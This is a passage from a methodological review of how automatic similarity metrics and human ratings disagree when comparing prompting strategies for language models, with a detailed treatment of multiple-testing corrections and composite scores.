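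A metric that needs no reference didn't solve the problem. On SIDE, Mastropaolo and colleagues' measure that compares a summary directly with the code, the Java programmers' comments scored 86 out of 100, StarChat-β's summaries 80 and GPT-4's 36. SIDE was trained on Java methods paired with their original comments, so its scores may partly reflect the style of such comments. The ratings that supported it were of summaries by older systems, so it needs new validation before anyone uses it on current models.

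### Few-shot prompting by BLEU and by a model judge

This comparison was between models, with the prompting strategy held constant. Sun and colleagues also compared five strategies, using 200 functions per language. Here they relied on scores from GPT-4, which had matched the volunteers' ratings better than any similarity metric. These are the few-shot scores minus the zero-shot scores, on the same scale from 1 to 5:

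| Model | Java | Python | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Instruct | +0.36 | +0.77 | +0.50 |
| StarChat-β | −0.21 | −0.48 | −0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.17 | +0.01 | −0.37 |
| GPT-4 | −0.12 | −0.39 | −0.24 |

Few-shot prompting scored lower in eight of the twelve comparisons, whereas earlier studies had found that it improved summaries. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier studies used BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. This is plausible, since examples lead a model to write like the references. But Sun and colleagues don't report BLEU for their zero-shot and few-shot summaries, and the studies also differ in other ways, so the choice of metric may not explain the disagreement.

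The model is one such difference. Ahmed and Devanbu (2022), in *Few-shot training LLMs for project-specific code-summarization*, used Codex, an early code-completion model. Its average BLEU score was 2.96 with no examples, 6.22 with one and 21.22 with ten. A gap of 18 points is too large to come only from phrasing. Ahmed and Devanbu explain that Codex continues a text from left to right, and that comments usually come before the code in its training data. Codex needed examples to learn that a comment should follow the code. Later models that follow instructions don't have this problem, so they have less to gain from examples under any metric.

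Ahmed and Devanbu's main experiment asked a narrower question: do examples from the same project work better than examples from other projects? Both prompts contained ten examples, and the same-project examples were always older than the function to be summarized. The p-values come from one-sided signed-rank tests over the functions in each project:

| Project | BLEU, other projects' examples | BLEU, same project's examples | Gain | p |
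|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildFly | 19.28 | 19.65 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| OrientDB | 20.11 | 22.34 | 2.23 | 0.17 |
| GeoPackage Android | 26.97 | 39.46 | 12.49 | < 0.01 |
| JAIN SLEE | 18.91 | 19.29 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Airflow | 22.23 | 23.03 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| TensorFlow Probability | 20.52 | 22.74 | 2.22 | < 0.01 |
| H2O-3 | 18.98 | 19.65 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Perceval | 26.95 | 28.82 | 1.87 | 0.04 |

All eight projects gained, so a two-sided signed-rank test over the projects gives p = 0.0078, the smallest value possible with eight projects. The average gain is 2.63 points, but GeoPackage Android accounts for 59% of the total gain, and without it the average is 1.22. Five of the eight gains are below two points, and Roy and colleagues found that increases that small did not reliably mean better summaries.

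The direction of the effect is therefore consistent, but it is unclear whether the higher scores reflect more helpful text. Ahmed and Devanbu expected a gain because every project has its own names, terms and documentation style. Using the right name for a component and repeating a stock phrase both raise BLEU, but only the first helps a reader. The study reports no other metric and no human ratings, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

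### A past commit raises similarity and lowers ratings

Ren and colleagues tested a similar kind of context, a past commit from the same project, with both metrics and human raters. As the opening section described, similarity to the programmer's message went up and human ratings went down. Averaging the changes over the four model settings gives a fuller picture:

| Change to the prompt | BLEU | Sentence cosine | Clarity | Completeness | Correctness |
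|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the issue to the diff | +3.39 | +5.04 | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.03 |
| Add a past commit as well | +5.28 | +1.68 | −0.25 | −0.43 | −0.22 |
| Replace the issue with a summary of it | −1.76 | −2.18 | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.02 |

The prompt with the past commit ranks first of the four prompts on every metric in every setting. In the human ratings, it comes last or joint last in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and criterion. Even the diff alone scores higher in 11 of the 12 and ties in the other. A researcher who relied on the five metrics would have chosen the prompt that the raters liked least, and would have had little reason to doubt the choice, because all five agreed.

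Adding the past commit to the prompt raised BLEU by 29% on average and sentence cosine by under 3%. The two metrics have different scales, but comparing this change with another change to the prompt largely avoids that problem. Adding the issue raised the cosine more than BLEU, while adding the past commit raised BLEU about three times as much as the cosine. The different scales can't explain this reversal, although the cosine may have had less room to rise once the prompt contained the issue.

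A simple model shows how two correctly calculated metrics can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a new prompt changes both the content of the texts and how closely their wording follows the project's habits:

difference on a metric = a × change in content + b × change in wording

If content gets worse by 1 unit and wording gets closer by 3, a metric that weights content by a and wording by b changes by 3b − a. That is a gain of 2 when a = 1 and b = 1, but a loss of 1 when a = 4 and b = 1. The metric shows a loss whenever a is more than three times b. Adding more wording metrics doesn't help, because they all have a small a and a large b.

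Weak references made the problem worse. The programmers' own messages averaged 3.18 for completeness. The generated messages averaged 3.66 with the diff and issue, but adding the past commit lowered their average to 3.23. Clarity and correctness also moved towards the programmers' averages. The models apparently learned to write more like the programmers, including omitting the same kinds of information. A gain in similarity can still reflect better messages, even with weak references. Adding the issue raised all five metrics and improved 10 of the 12 ratings, probably because issues contain information that both the programmer and the model needed.

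Two details of the design complicate the comparison. The prompts without a past commit include a fixed sample message, "[SQL] Add null check in wrapperFor (inside HiveInspectors)." The prompt with the past commit omits this sample, so the past commit isn't the only difference between them. Ren and colleagues also removed leading labels such as "[SPARK-XXXXX]" from all messages before the raters saw them, but they describe this step only for the human evaluation. If the labels remained when they calculated the metrics, a past commit could have raised the scores by showing the model a label that the raters never saw. Scoring the messages again without labels would show how much the labels affected the results.

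The statistical evidence is also limited. Ren and colleagues report no significance tests and no measure of agreement between their two raters. The paper gives only averages across its six projects, so readers can't tell whether the ratings fell in every project.

Completeness nevertheless falls by 0.36 to 0.55 points across the four settings, which is too much to ignore. If the paired differences for individual commits have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the standard error over 50 commits is 0.11, and each decline is more than three standard errors from zero. That standard deviation is a guess, and the result applies only to commits from these projects as rated by these two people.

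*Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs* (2025) found a similar conflict outside software. Five experts rated 100 answers for helpfulness, conciseness and correctness. Retrieval-augmented generation, which adds retrieved documents to the prompt, consistently had the highest BLEU scores, but for the two models without extra training, the experts preferred answers from the plain and few-shot prompts. This is only modest support because the 100 answers were spread over several methods and models, leaving few answers per method.

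Similarity and quality don't always conflict. The review by Farjana and colleagues lists several studies of code summaries in which lexical metrics agreed poorly with human ratings, but also one in which higher BLEU and METEOR scores went with higher ratings. A study's ranking isn't necessarily wrong just because it uses BLEU.

### Opposite signs and unequal significance

Ren and colleagues' results for structured summaries look like another reversal. A language model condensed each issue into five fields, including the affected function and the reason for the change. Using this summary instead of the full issue lowered all five metrics in all four settings but raised average completeness. Ren and colleagues conclude that the summaries can improve perceived completeness.

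This conclusion rests on an average gain of 0.04 points, or 17 points in total across the 400 ratings for each prompt (two raters, 50 commits and four settings). The corresponding total for the past commit was a loss of 172 points. Completeness also fell in one of the four settings. Summaries lowered similarity without a clear effect on ratings, which is a reason to distrust the metrics as a guide to quality but not evidence that summaries are better.

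Small differences with opposite signs are common even when two strategies are equally good. If the true difference is zero on both metrics, and the estimated differences follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then

probability of opposite signs = arccos(r) ÷ π

This gives a 50% chance of disagreement for unrelated metrics, 33% for a correlation of 0.5 and 14% for a correlation of 0.9. A study with five metrics will therefore often find some disagreement by chance.

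Confidence intervals help distinguish these cases. If one metric's interval lies entirely above zero and another's lies entirely below zero, the study has good evidence of a reversal, subject to a correction for the number of metrics. If one interval excludes zero and the other includes it, the estimated differences may still have the same sign, as with ROUGE-L and sentence cosine in the invented example with eight projects.

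*Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025) provides a real example. Six models summarized the abstracts of eight papers on yeast biotechnology. The baseline prompt was "Summarise:" followed by the abstract. An alternative prompt asked for "a concise abstract summarising this text". For each of six metrics, Jaaouine and King tested the 48 paired differences with a signed-rank test, using Holm's method to correct for multiple tests, and with a bootstrap interval for the median. They counted a result as significant only if both methods agreed.

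The request for a concise abstract significantly lowered BERTScore, sentence cosine and METEOR, but none of the three ROUGE metrics. Jaaouine and King infer that the prompt reduced similarity of meaning and may not have affected word overlap. This inference is doubtful because their bootstrap intervals excluded zero for all three ROUGE metrics, and only the corrected signed-rank tests failed to reach significance. The result is better described as strong evidence of a change on three metrics and weaker evidence on the other three.

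To claim that a prompt affects two metrics differently, a researcher has to test the difference between the effects. Suppose 48 independent texts give an average change of −0.45 standard deviations on a semantic metric and −0.25 on ROUGE. The p-values are 0.002 and 0.08, so only the semantic metric shows a significant change. If the two sets of paired differences have a correlation of r, the standard error of the gap between the two effects is roughly

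√((2 − 2r) ÷ n)

With r = 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 0.14. The gap of 0.20 is then 1.4 standard errors from zero (p = 0.17), so the data don't show that the prompt affected the metrics differently.

Significance is also a poor guide to the size of an effect. In Ahmed and Devanbu's table, same-project examples gained 0.37 BLEU points in WildFly with p = 0.03, and 2.23 points in OrientDB with p = 0.17. The two projects supplied almost the same number of functions, 431 and 423. Someone who counted only significant results would include WildFly's small gain and leave out OrientDB's larger one.

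The 48 differences in Jaaouine and King's study are not independent either, because all six models summarized the same eight abstracts. The sample size for a claim about abstracts in general is therefore eight. The study covered 60 combinations of prompt, metric and reference. If the correction included all 60, even a prompt that won on all eight abstracts would have a corrected p-value of 0.47.

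### When the reference is the source text

Jaaouine and King also tried repeating part of the abstract at the end of the prompt. They repeated either one or two "key" sentences, chosen by their similarity to the terms "result", "method" and "conclusion", or one or two random sentences from the rest of the abstract. All four versions significantly raised the three ROUGE metrics. Averaged over all six metrics, the scores were:

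| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Request for a concise abstract | 0.505 |
| Baseline | 0.545 |
| One key sentence repeated | 0.594 |
| Two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| One random sentence repeated | 0.646 |
| Two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

Jaaouine and King take this as a sign that prompts can affect hallucinations, which they define as statements that conflict with the supplied text. They used similarity as an indirect measure of accuracy and did not count false statements. They compared each summary with the abstract it summarized, so a model that copied the abstract unchanged would get the best possible score.

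An invented example shows how far the scores can depart from accuracy. Take a true abstract of 200 words and four possible outputs:

| Output | ROUGE-1 F1 | METEOR | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete copy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Copy with "increases" changed to "decreases" | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1 |
| An exact extract of 100 words | 0.667 | 0.526 | 0 |
| An exact extract of 50 words | 0.400 | 0.270 | 0 |

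The only output with an error ranks second. The accurate extracts score much lower because they omit details, as a summary should. This suggests a simpler explanation for the concise prompt's results: a model that follows the instruction writes less, so its text covers less of the abstract. METEOR is especially sensitive to such omissions.

The models could have copied almost any of the abstracts in full, since the abstracts had between 119 and 228 words and the models could write up to 300 tokens, or about 225 words of English. The paper doesn't report how long the summaries were or how much text the models copied.

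The success of the random sentences is another reason for caution. If repetition worked by drawing attention to important content, key sentences should have helped more than random ones. The method for choosing key sentences is crude, so it may not have picked the most important ones. Still, the results fit the idea that repeating any part of the text tends to make a model reproduce more of it.

The study supports the claim that, for these eight abstracts, repeating sentences brought the summaries closer to the source in wording. It doesn't show whether repetition increased or reduced hallucinations. Testing that would require splitting each summary into statements and checking each one against the abstract. The results should include the number of statements as well as the share that is false, because a longer summary has more opportunities for error.

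### Content, structure and template text in assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a requirement such as safety or security. It splits a main claim into smaller claims and links each one to its evidence. Engineers often start from a pattern, which is a template with placeholders for the details of a particular system. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo fill in such patterns for four systems, including an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and compared the results with assurance cases written by people.

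Eight of Odu and colleagues' prompts contained the pattern and formal rules describing its structure. These prompts differed in whether they also included a worked example, an explanation of the notation, and information about the system. The team ran each prompt five times and reported median scores on three metrics. Their "exact match" metric measures character similarity using an approximate string-matching library, so it gives partial credit.

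Comparing the fullest prompt with the prompt that had only the pattern and rules gives eight results per metric, one for each combination of system and model:

| Metric | Full prompt higher | Rules-only prompt higher | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| BLEU | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The preferred prompt depends on the metric. The sharpest conflict is for a system called GPCA with GPT-4o. The rules-only prompt leads on exact match by 0.35 to 0.26, but trails on BLEU by 0.23 to 0.32 and on cosine similarity by 0.27 to 0.81. In this case, the prompt that Odu and colleagues judged best overall, which omits only the explanation of the notation, has the lowest exact-match and BLEU scores of the eight prompts.

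Template text may be the reason. Both prompts contain the pattern's fixed wording, and a model can get a good deal of character overlap by repeating it. But without information about the system, the model can't fill the placeholders with the correct specific terms. Odu and colleagues call their cosine measure semantic similarity, but they name no embedding model and cite work on term weighting. The measure may therefore compare weighted word counts, which would make it sensitive to missing technical terms.

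The choice of worked example also appears to matter much more when outputs are scored by exact match than by cosine similarity. For BlueROV2, an underwater vehicle, GPT-4o's exact-match score was 0.65 with one example and 0.20 or 0.21 with each of three others. The cosine scores for the same four examples were all between 0.86 and 0.89. Differences in layout or length could produce this pattern, and the outputs did vary in length. In one BlueROV2 comparison, GPT-4o's argument had 42 elements, GPT-4 Turbo's had 18, and the human version had 24.

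The study can't establish which metric is right. Two of the researchers rated how reasonable the assurance cases were, but only for one prompt, so there is no human ranking of the prompts to check the metrics against. The eight comparisons also reuse the same four systems. Even if one prompt scored higher on all four, the two-sided signed-rank p-value would be 0.125.

Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, examined such cases in more detail. They treated each statement as a node and each link between statements as an edge. They then compared GPT-4o's assurance cases with human ones, using data from Odu and colleagues and from an earlier study by Sivakumar and colleagues:

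| Source of the cases | Average cosine | Node recall | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 0.042 | 0.990 | 0.176 |
| Odu and colleagues | 0.105 | 0.753 | 0.503 |

The low cosine suggests that the texts have almost nothing in common, but the high node recall suggests that the model recovered most of the human statements. Ikhwantri and Marijan accept the reading based on node recall and conclude that the model captures content more reliably than structure.

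Their definition of node recall doesn't justify that conclusion. The method pairs human and generated statements one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Recall is the share of human statements that have a partner. As the paper defines it, the pairing has no minimum similarity, so a statement can get a partner with a completely different meaning. Node recall then depends only on the number of statements:

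node recall = smaller number of statements ÷ number of human statements

The averages fit this explanation. In the data from Odu and colleagues, the human cases averaged 24.20 statements and the generated ones 17.14, so the expected recall is 0.71, close to the reported 0.753. In the other data, the generated cases averaged more statements than the human ones (16.15 against 11.50), so the expected recall is 1, close to the reported 0.990. Node recall probably measures length here, so it doesn't contradict the low cosine similarity. Requiring each pair to meet a minimum similarity, set by comparing unrelated statements, would make node recall measure content.

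The edge scores also need careful interpretation because they reflect both the original generation and a later step. The original data contained the generated statements without their links, so Ikhwantri and Marijan asked GPT-4o to add the links afterwards.

Content and structure are nevertheless different properties. An assurance case can contain every necessary statement but attach a test result to the wrong claim. A prompt that improves the statements but weakens the links between them should score higher on a good measure of content and lower on a good measure of structure. Both scores would be correct, and averaging them would hide the weaker links.

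### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Several causes can operate at once. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the past commit probably changed the wording, and the weak references meant that closer imitation could lower quality. Each cause leaves different traces in the data:

| Possible cause | What the data would show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Small differences, with at least one interval that includes zero | Test the gap between the effects, or add projects |
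| Weak references | Raters prefer the generated texts to the references | Repeat the comparison on items with good references |
| Copied wording | BLEU rises much more than sentence cosine, compared with other changes to the prompt | Remove labels and stock phrases, then score again |
| Length or format | Scores follow the number of words | Apply the same length limit and format to both strategies |
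| Properties that really differ | Raters also find that one property improves and another gets worse | Report the properties separately |

It makes sense to consider chance first, because a disagreement that the data don't establish needs no explanation. The check for weak references may reduce a conflict without removing it, since METEOR agreed only moderately with the raters in the study by Zeng and colleagues, even with good references.

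Setting a length limit before generating the texts controls for length more reliably than selecting pairs of outputs that happen to have the same length, because the strategy affects length. If few-shot messages are usually short, the ones that match a long zero-shot message in length are unusual, so the comparison no longer describes typical output.

To check for copied wording, a researcher can count the four-word sequences in each output that also occur in the example messages but not in the diff or issue. If the gain in BLEU comes mostly from outputs with many such sequences, copying is a likely explanation. This correlation doesn't prove that copying caused the gain, because a very similar past commit may supply both useful information and phrases to copy.

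Combining Ahmed and Devanbu's design with that of Ren and colleagues could separate the two more clearly. One prompt would contain a past commit from the same project, and the other a commit from a different project with an equally similar diff. The prompts would have the same length and format, and raters would judge the outputs without project labels. If the same-project example raised BLEU but not the ratings, the gain would reflect the project's phrasing. If it raised both, the project's vocabulary would probably be helping readers too.

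## How can one conclusion be drawn from several metrics and many tests?

A researcher who tests five metrics has five chances to find a significant difference. If the strategies don't differ and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive among k tests at the 0.05 level is

1 − 0.95^k

This probability, called the family-wise error rate, is 14% for three tests, 23% for five and 37% for nine. For 100 tests it is 99.4%, as Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*.

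The number of tests grows quickly because each pair of prompts can be compared on every model and every metric. Ren and colleagues have six pairs of prompts, four model settings and five metrics, so testing every combination would take 120 tests. If the prompts were all equally good, about six of those tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

Metrics computed on the same texts are correlated, so their false positives tend to occur together. If the paired differences on three metrics have pairwise correlations of 0.9, the family-wise error rate is about 8%, which is lower than the 14% for independent tests but still well above 5%.

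Testing three metrics and publishing only the one with the smallest p-value gives the same false-positive rate as publishing all three and treating any significant result as a finding. When only one result is published, readers also can't correct for the other two tests, because they don't know about them.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

In the invented example with eight projects, the Bonferroni correction multiplies each signed-rank p-value by three, the number of metrics. The p-value rises from 0.016 to 0.047 for ROUGE-L, from 0.078 to 0.23 for BERTScore and from 0.74 to 1 for sentence cosine.

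Holm's method is never weaker than Bonferroni and often stronger:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by k, the next by k − 1, and so on down to 1.
3. If a result is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match.
4. Accept differences in order until a corrected p-value exceeds 0.05.

For the eight projects this gives 0.047, 0.16 and 0.74. To see why the method works, suppose k₀ of the differences don't really exist. When the method reaches the first of these, at least k₀ tests remain, so the p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ k₀ to count as significant. The chance that any of the k₀ p-values is that small is at most k₀ × 0.05 ÷ k₀, or 5%. This holds however strongly the tests depend on each other.

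The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among all the differences a study reports. The researcher compares the i-th smallest of k p-values with 0.05 × i ÷ k, finds the largest i for which the p-value is at or below this threshold, and accepts the i differences with the smallest p-values. The limit is guaranteed if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. The procedure suits a researcher who screens 40 prompts and will retest the promising ones, but it is less suited to a single headline claim, which could be one of the false discoveries.

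*Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions* (Nava-Muñoz, Graff and Escalante, 2024) shows how much the choice of correction for multiple tests matters. In a contest to detect sexist social media posts, 31 entries formed 465 pairs. Without correction, 81 pairs did not differ significantly. The number rose to 89 with Benjamini–Hochberg, 118 with Holm and 133 with Bonferroni.

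### Which tests belong together

A correction for multiple testing applies to a set of tests called the family. The family should include every test that could have led the researcher to make the same claim. If a significant result on any of five metrics would have justified the claim that few-shot prompting is better, the tests on all five belong to the family, including unreported ones.

The doctoral thesis *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (Kolthoff, 2026) tested whether GPT-4 could tell if an app screen implemented a given user story. Across 210 cases, zero-shot prompting was right in 85.2%, and a chain-of-thought prompt with a high randomness setting was right in 78.6%. In 30 cases only one of the two was right, and in 22 of those it was zero-shot prompting. McNemar's test gave p = 0.018.

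This was one of 21 comparisons among seven prompt settings: one zero-shot, two few-shot and four chain-of-thought versions that differed in randomness. After Holm's correction the p-value was 0.370. The right correction depends on what Kolthoff wanted to claim:

| Family | Tests | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of settings | 21 | 0.370 |
| Zero-shot against every other setting | 6 | 0.106 |
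| Zero-shot against every chain-of-thought version | 4 | 0.070 |
| This one comparison, planned in advance | 1 | 0.018 |

Only the last family gives a significant result, and using it would require a reason to single out that chain-of-thought version before seeing the results. That version had the lowest accuracy of the four, so choosing it afterwards would exaggerate the difference.

Strong results can remain significant after correction. In a second task, the model had to find the parts of the screen that implemented each story. Thirteen of the 21 comparisons had p-values below 0.05 before Holm's correction, and 11 still did afterwards.

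Kolthoff also had people rate generated app screens on eight qualities, such as visual appeal and completeness. The thesis corrects for comparing several pairs of methods within each quality, but not for testing eight qualities. This is reasonable if each quality is treated as a separate claim. But for the claim that a method improves at least one quality, the family-wise error rate could approach 34% (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34).

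Correcting for multiple tests can have almost no effect when the tests are split into small families. Nava-Muñoz and colleagues compared five entries in a contest on Basque tweets and treated each entry's comparisons with lower-ranked entries as a separate family. The fourth entry had only one such comparison, so its p-value of 0.0427 stayed the same under every correction. Another comparison's p-value stayed at 0.0330 under Holm. If the claim concerns the whole ranking, all ten comparisons form one family, and Holm raises both p-values to about 0.17. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction raises 0.0330 to 0.055 and 0.0427 to 0.061.

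### Using the correlation among metrics

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence among tests, so they demand more than necessary when metrics overlap. The max-T method estimates the dependence from the data. For a comparison of two strategies on several metrics, it works like this:

1. Calculate a test statistic for each metric, on a common scale.
2. Randomly swap the strategies' labels in some projects, and make the same swaps for every metric.
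3. Recalculate all the statistics and record the largest, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat this for many or all combinations of swaps.
5. For each metric, the corrected p-value is the share of recorded maxima at least as large as its observed statistic.

Using the same swaps for every metric preserves the correlation between metrics. If two metrics always move together, the second doesn't change the maximum, so including it doesn't reduce the test's power. The Romano–Wolf method also works in steps, as Holm's does. If the strongest difference is significant, the method leaves out that metric and recalculates the maxima for the rest.

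With three metrics, correlations of 0.9 and a large sample, the significance threshold for each p-value would be about 0.029 under max-T and 0.017 under Bonferroni.

The gain can vanish in a small sample. The eight projects have 256 possible combinations of swaps, and ROUGE-L is at least as lopsided as in the data in four of them. BERTScore is that lopsided in four others, and sentence cosine in four more. The corrected p-value for ROUGE-L is therefore 12 ÷ 256, or 0.047, the same as with Bonferroni. For BERTScore, the Romano–Wolf method gives 0.148 instead of Holm's 0.156.

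Arawjo considers Bonferroni a poor fit when comparisons share items, because such comparisons are strongly dependent, and warns against overly conservative corrections in small evaluations. Arawjo's software instead widens the confidence intervals of all pairwise comparisons together, but it needs at least 15 items, so it can't be used with eight projects. The bootstrap is also weak in small samples, as are the versions of max-T and Romano–Wolf that use it. With few projects, label swaps are safer than the bootstrap, and Holm is simpler and loses little power.

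### Five rules and what each one allows

Corrections control false positives, but they don't settle how to interpret a mix of significant and non-significant results across metrics. The same problem arises in clinical trials when a treatment can affect several outcomes, and medical statisticians have standard rules for it. A trial can have a single primary endpoint, co-primary endpoints that must all improve, or multiple primary endpoints of which only one must improve. Trials of Alzheimer's drugs, for example, have traditionally had to show a benefit for both cognition and everyday functioning.

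The same distinctions apply to similarity metrics:

| Rule | What a positive result shows | Result for the eight projects |
|---|---|---|
| Primary metric | Higher scores on the metric named in advance | p = 0.016, 0.078 or 0.74, depending on the metric |
| All-metrics rule | Higher scores on every metric | Fails, because the largest p-value is 0.74 |
| Any-metric rule with Holm | Higher scores on the metrics that pass | ROUGE-L passes at 0.047 |
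| Fixed order | Higher scores on each metric before the first failure | Depends on the order |
| Composite score | A higher weighted average | p = 0.11 with equal weights |

A primary metric needs no correction because it involves only one test. The paper can still report the other metrics as description, but a significant result on one of them can't support the main claim if the result on the primary metric isn't significant. The primary metric has to be chosen before the results are known because the conclusion can depend on the choice. In the row for the eight projects, only one of the three metrics would have supported few-shot prompting.

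The all-metrics rule also needs no correction for multiple tests, provided that all the differences point in the same direction. Suppose few-shot prompting improves ROUGE-L and BERTScore but not sentence cosine. The claim that it improves all three is then false, and a researcher will make it only if the test for sentence cosine gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other metrics to pass as well cannot make this error more common.

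Requiring every test to be significant lowers power. If each of three tests has 80% power, all three are significant 51% of the time when the tests are independent, and at most 80% of the time when they are perfectly correlated. Missing significance on one test therefore doesn't show that the metrics disagree. Significance on all three guards against chance differences, but it doesn't show that people would rate the text higher. In the study by Ren and colleagues, adding a past commit raised all five metrics while human ratings fell.

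The any-metric rule has more power but supports a narrower claim. Holm's result for the eight projects supports the claim that few-shot prompting gives higher ROUGE-L scores, but not the broader claim that it gives more similar messages, because the other two similarity metrics provide no clear evidence of that.

In fixed-order testing, the researcher chooses the order of the metrics in advance, tests each at the full 0.05 level, and stops at the first non-significant result. This keeps the chance of any false claim to at most 5%, because a false claim can occur only if the first metric without a real effect gives a false positive. For the eight projects, the order ROUGE-L, BERTScore, sentence cosine gives one significant result before testing stops, while an order that begins with BERTScore gives none. The method suits hypotheses with a natural order, such as testing whether messages convey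 more of the right content before testing whether they sound more like the project's own.

Comparing more strategies can make significance impossible, because each one adds tests to correct for. A study that compares three new strategies with zero-shot prompting on three metrics has nine tests. With eight projects, the smallest possible signed-rank p-value is 2 ÷ 256, so the smallest Holm-corrected value is 9 × 2 ÷ 256, or 0.070. Even a strategy that won on every metric in every project would not reach significance at the 0.05 level. A ninth project would lower the smallest corrected value to 0.035.

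The researcher could also combine two rules by using the largest of a strategy's three p-values to test the claim that it improves all three metrics, then correcting for the three such claims. With eight projects, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 3 × 2 ÷ 256, or 0.023. This design can detect a strategy that is consistently better, but it will miss one that improves only one metric.

A validated primary metric is usually the best choice for a claim about quality. The all-metrics rule is useful when the metrics measure different properties and the claim requires all of them. With BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, the rule is mostly a stricter test of word overlap.

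### Averaging metrics into a composite

A researcher can average several metrics into a composite score for each item or project, and then run only one test. This avoids the multiplicity problem if the researcher fixes the formula in advance. Trying several formulas brings the problem back, because the researcher can then choose among their tests. For the eight projects, the plain average of the three differences gives p = 0.11. Giving ROUGE-L twice the weight of the others lowers this to 0.039, and leaving out sentence cosine lowers it to 0.016.

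Scales also act as hidden weights. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, averaged three metrics to score summaries of 850 EU legal documents. For each metric, this was the gap between the best and worst of 15 models:

| Metric | Gap between best and worst model |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.121 |
| SemScore (an embedding metric) | 0.188 |
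| Factual correctness (rated by a language model) | 0.470 |

Factual correctness largely determines the ranking, even though the metrics have equal weights. A model that leads another by half the range on factual correctness gains 0.235 points in the total, which is more than the whole range of either other metric.

Dalerci and colleagues also checked whether the models ranked the same under three different prompts. Kendall's coefficient between the rankings averaged 0.615 for the individual metrics and 0.683 for the composite, so two prompts put about 84% of model pairs in the same order under the composite, compared with 81% under the individual metrics. Factual correctness alone reached 0.695, which contradicts their conclusion that the composite gives more stable rankings than any single metric. The composite was more stable than BERTScore (0.505) and SemScore (0.644), possibly because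 it mostly follows factual correctness.

Stability isn't validity either. Word counts could rank models almost identically under every prompt without indicating which summaries are good.

Dividing each metric by its standard deviation before averaging gives the metrics similar influence, but opposite changes can still cancel out. A strategy that gains one standard deviation on structure and loses one on content gets a composite of zero, the same as a strategy that changes nothing. A composite is useful when someone can justify how it weighs one metric against another, for instance because users would accept a small loss of content for a large gain in clarity. Otherwise, the difference on each metric should appear next to the composite.

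### Pooling every difference into one test

Some researchers keep the metrics separate but put all their paired differences into one list. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether giving a language model the correct answer improves its reasoning. In one experiment, models looked for errors in 200 mathematical solutions, and three metrics produced 600 differences for the signed-rank test. In another, models wrote out their reasoning for 125 problems, and four metrics produced 500 differences.

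The study still has only 200 solutions and 125 problems. Suppose few-shot prompting wins in all five projects of a study, which gives p = 0.0625. If the researcher adds two metrics that are exact copies of the first, the list has 15 wins out of 15, and p falls to 2 ÷ 2¹⁵, or 0.00006, even though the copies add no information. Real metrics overlap less, but the design effect still applies. With four metrics and an average correlation of 0.3 between their differences, 500 differences carry about as much information as 263 independent ones. This would raise one of the study's p-values from 0.030 to about 0.12.

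A pooled signed-rank test ranks the differences from all metrics against each other, so rescaling one metric can change the result. Pooling the 24 differences from the eight projects gives p = 0.037, but multiplying BERTScore by ten gives p = 0.009, even though the texts are the same. Ling and colleagues defend pooling on the grounds that all their metrics range from 0 to 1 and that rescaling one metric doesn't change the signed-rank test. The second claim is true of a test on one metric, but not of a pooled test.

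This problem can occur even when the metrics share a range. One metric in the first experiment is whether the model locates the first error. If each item is scored yes or no, all nonzero differences on this metric will have the maximum size and receive the highest ranks.

Pooling also hides differences between metrics. On a reading-comprehension test, the pooled result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was a highly significant improvement (p < 0.001). Two of its four metrics rose by 0.02, but another fell by 0.01 and grammar fell by 0.02.

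Ling and colleagues found no significant benefit in 11 of 12 tests on the mathematical solutions. This main conclusion is less vulnerable to an overstated sample size, which usually makes significance easier to reach. The twelfth test had p = 0.012, which Holm's correction would raise to 0.14. They could have obtained one result per experiment by averaging the standardized metrics for each item and testing the 200 or 125 averages, depending on the experiment.

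### Counting the metrics or projects that support a claim

There is a middle ground between requiring one success and requiring all of them. Dror and colleagues adapt a method by Benjamini and Heller that asks whether an effect exists in at least u out of N cases. Their cases are data sets, though they note that the framework extends to several metrics. The simplest version uses the u-th smallest p-value:

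p for "at least u of N" = (N − u + 1) × (u-th smallest p-value)

With u = 1, this is Bonferroni's version of the any-metric rule, and with u = N, it is the all-metrics rule. The researcher starts at u = 1 and increases u until the result is no longer significant. In the three-metric example, the values for u = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.047, 0.16 and 0.74, so the data support an effect on at least one metric.

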